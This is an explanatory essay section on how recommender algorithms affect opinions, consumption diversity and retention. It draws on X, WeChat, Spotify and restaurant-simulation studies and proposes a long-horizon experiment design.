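In a longer experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The ranking code that the company published that year scores posts by the predicted chances of likes, replies and other responses, so the algorithm appears to have been greedy rather than a reinforcement learner.

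*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved to the right on several current issues. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

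Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

In an MDP, the list of followed accounts is part of the state, and turning off the algorithm does not reset that list. So an experiment that only turns an algorithm off could find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's opinions. Bocconi University contrasts the X result with a study from the 2020 US election, in which turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Lasting changes to the state may explain part of that difference, though the platforms and years also differ.

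The X experiment is evidence that a feed can change opinions, but not that a narrow feed does. The average user's shift in one direction doesn't show that each side was hearing only itself, because a feed could push people to the right while showing them a wider range of posts than before.

### Why wider exposure may change little

Wider exposure widens consumption only to the extent that people choose the unfamiliar items. Suppose someone clicks on 20% of the familiar items they see and 5% of the unfamiliar ones. If 10% of the feed is unfamiliar, unfamiliar items make up 2.7% of the clicks. Raising their share of the feed by 40 percentage points, to 50%, raises their share of clicks by about 17 points, to 20%, and reduces total clicks by about a third.

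People seem to prefer the familiar. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports a randomized field experiment with over 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat, which compared selection by an algorithm with endorsements from friends. In every experimental group, users were more likely to click on the redundant and less diverse articles among those they saw. Diversity here means the range of content, not exposure to opposing political views. The clicks are immediate responses to single articles, so the result is compatible with people getting bored later. The experiment did not compare shorter and longer planning horizons.

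However, better-chosen unfamiliar items can evidently overcome some of the preference for the familiar, as Google's multiplier for new topics did. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes Spotify's online tests of GLIDE, a podcast recommender that uses a listener's current context as well as established habits. Spotify reported that GLIDE increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%.

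Whether watching different videos changes people's opinions is just as uncertain. Liu and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Someone can watch an opposing video and reject its argument, or accept a fact from it without changing sides. In the experiment with fixed sequences, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, yet the increasingly extreme videos did not change their views.

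So a recommender can achieve exposure diversity without visibly affecting either of the other two. Exposure diversity may still be worthwhile, since someone may value having the choice. But we can't tell from the feed alone whether people's interests or opinions have broadened.

### Varied listening and staying on Spotify

The best-known data on variety and retention are older and mostly correlational. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million listeners in July 2019. They represented each song as a vector, with songs that often share a playlist close together. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of their songs and the mean of those vectors. "Generalists", who listen widely, have low scores, and "specialists" have high scores.

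For most listeners, the songs Spotify chose were more alike than the songs they chose themselves. Spotify's choices here include charts, radio stations and playlists by human editors, so this comparison does not measure a single recommender or a reinforcement learner. People may also turn to a playlist because they want similar music.

Another weakness of the score is that it can be higher simply because someone played fewer songs. If the songs are unrelated, the average similarity is 1/√n for n songs, which is 0.5 for four songs and 0.2 for 25. Someone who played only a few songs from Spotify's playlists would therefore seem to have narrower taste there, even if Spotify had picked those songs at random. The paper describes no adjustment for this when comparing the two kinds of listening.

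Its retention results do compare people with similar levels of activity. Anderson and colleagues took paying subscribers from July 2018 and checked whether they were still active a year later. Among the least active listeners, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists at a rate 5 points above it. Among highly active listeners, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below it. The pattern is the same as in the Kuaishou and Last.fm logs behind DORL, but over a year instead of a day.

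The researchers point out that broad listening and staying subscribed could both be signs of an enthusiastic music lover. Listening breadth was also fairly stable from one year to the next, which suggests that it is partly a personal trait. People whose listening became more varied over the year also shifted towards music they chose themselves, but that doesn't show that recommendations had kept their listening narrow.

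The paper's one randomized test lasted a week and changed only the order of songs in playlists such as "All Out 80s". Ranking songs by similarity to the listener's taste instead of by popularity raised the number of songs streamed by 26% for specialists and by 10% for generalists, the listeners with broad tastes. The test did not measure whether the change affected retention or the variety of people's later listening.

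*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) cites stronger causal evidence from a separate randomized field experiment on Spotify. In that experiment, recommendations made each person's listening less varied, while listening across all users became more varied.

### Two models of slower change

Simulations and theory can cover years, but they rely on assumptions about how people behave. Weng and colleagues simulated about three years of restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 residents per area (8,000 in Chicago) from phone location data, and let a recommender decide where each resident ate. It could suggest only places within reach that still had room, and it retrained every week on the visits it had caused. They tested four recommenders, all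 conventional predictors rather than reinforcement learners.

The outcome was neither the range of content nor exposure to opposing views, but how evenly a person shares space with people from four income groups. If τ is the share of a person's exposure that comes from each group, segregation is

$$S = \frac{2}{3}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\left|\tau_q - \frac{1}{4}\right|$$

Segregation is 0 for an even mix of groups and 1 if the person meets only one group. A mix of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gives ⅔ × 0.40, or about 0.27. The table shows the results for Boston, where segregation in the residents' real visits was 0.291.

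| Recommender | What it ranks by | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Venues left without visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | the resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| ItemKNN | venues that share visitors | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| UserKNN | visits by similar residents | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Markov | everyone's moves between places | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |

In all four cities, the more accurate recommenders left people more segregated, and the most accurate one left them 15–21% more segregated than they are in reality. People often return to the same places, so a recommender that sends them back scores well on past data but keeps them among the same people. ItemKNN was only 4–5% less accurate than UR-POI, and it produced less segregation and fewer empty venues in every city.

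The two kinds of diversity conflicted under UserKNN. It mixed people from different income groups, partly by sending many of them to the same restaurants, but it also left more venues empty than any other algorithm tested. A venue counted as empty if no simulated resident visited it in three months, so real customers might have kept such a place open.

Weng and colleagues then re-ranked the recommendations in Boston, adding a bonus for venues that few residents had visited recently. The bonus resembles SMORL's novelty reward but acts directly on the final ranking. When they limited the loss of accuracy to 15%, the share of venues without visits fell by 54–75%. Segregation fell by 4–14% under three of the recommenders and rose by 1% under Markov. Under UR-POI, segregation fell from 21% to 13% above the real level.

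The main simulation assumes that residents follow every recommendation and never tire of a restaurant. In Boston, the four recommenders kept the same ranking by segregation when residents followed fewer recommendations, but the sizes of the effects depend on this assumption.

The other model, which centers on boredom, comes from a theoretical paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* that Knight (2026) summarizes in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. The model assumes that enjoyment of a style first rises with exposure, then falls once the style becomes overfamiliar. This curve combines the habit and satiation examples from earlier sections.

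A platform can misjudge such tastes in two ways. The first is to judge them too early. Suppose a listener rates familiar disco 0.6 on every play, but rates hip-hop 0.2 on the first play, 0.5 on the second and 0.9 after that. After three plays, hip-hop totals 1.6 and disco 1.8, so a platform that ended its test there would reject hip-hop. After four plays, hip-hop leads by 2.5 to 2.4. If neither genre goes stale, an agent with γ above about 0.69 would choose hip-hop despite the low early ratings. In the habit example, patience led the agent to show topic A forever, but if A eventually went stale, a patient agent would also have reason to stop showing it for a while.

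The second mistake is to treat engagement as a fixed property of the music, when the platform's past recommendations helped produce it. The platform's predictions can then be perfectly accurate, because it never creates the conditions that would prove them wrong. A longer horizon alone does not correct this. The agent's state also needs to include how familiar each style has become, just as it needed to include the last topic in the satiation example.

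In Knight's model, a moderate amount of prediction error improves listeners' long-run welfare by giving them a break from overplayed styles and exposing them to unfamiliar ones. Too much error makes them worse off. The model uses no data from listeners, and Salvador notes that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. One testable prediction is that recommenders that optimize short-term engagement should bore people faster than human curators do.

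### The missing experiment

None of the tests described so far randomly assigned people to recommenders that differed only in how far ahead they planned, and then followed what those people saw, chose and came to like. Such an experiment would need three groups:

- The first gets a greedy recommender, with γ = 0.
- The second gets the same recommender with a long planning horizon.
- The third gets the long horizon and a reward for diversity.

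A fourth group, with the diversity reward but no planning, would show whether the reward works without planning. Everything else, including the candidate items and the immediate reward, should be identical across groups. Each recommender should also retrain only on its own group's data, so that one group's behavior does not affect what the others are recommended.

The experiment should run for many months, ideally a year. It should measure the variety of each person's feed over whole weeks, using both narrow and broad categories, and separately record what they choose and whether they keep coming back. At the end, everyone should see the same neutral selection of items for a while, so that differences in their choices would show whether the recommenders had changed their tastes.

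The long-horizon group should see more variety than the greedy group if satiation is stronger than attachment, and less if attachment is stronger. If the diversity reward makes the third group's feed more varied but its members keep choosing the same few topics, the reward has changed little beyond their exposure.

A large platform can manage the sample sizes needed to detect small changes. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 80.5% in the share of people still active, an experiment needs about 100,000 people in each of two groups. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in an evenly split opinion takes about 40,000 survey answers per group. Both samples are far larger than those of Liu and colleagues, who had trouble recruiting enough people for their experiments.

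Pinterest's live test of RecoMind had 40 million users, so platforms can run large enough experiments. But *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) points out that platforms rarely publish such tests, and that ethical constraints limit experiments on polarization. A company would have to keep some users on a possibly worse feed for a year, and then be willing to publish evidence that its recommender had changed what they like.
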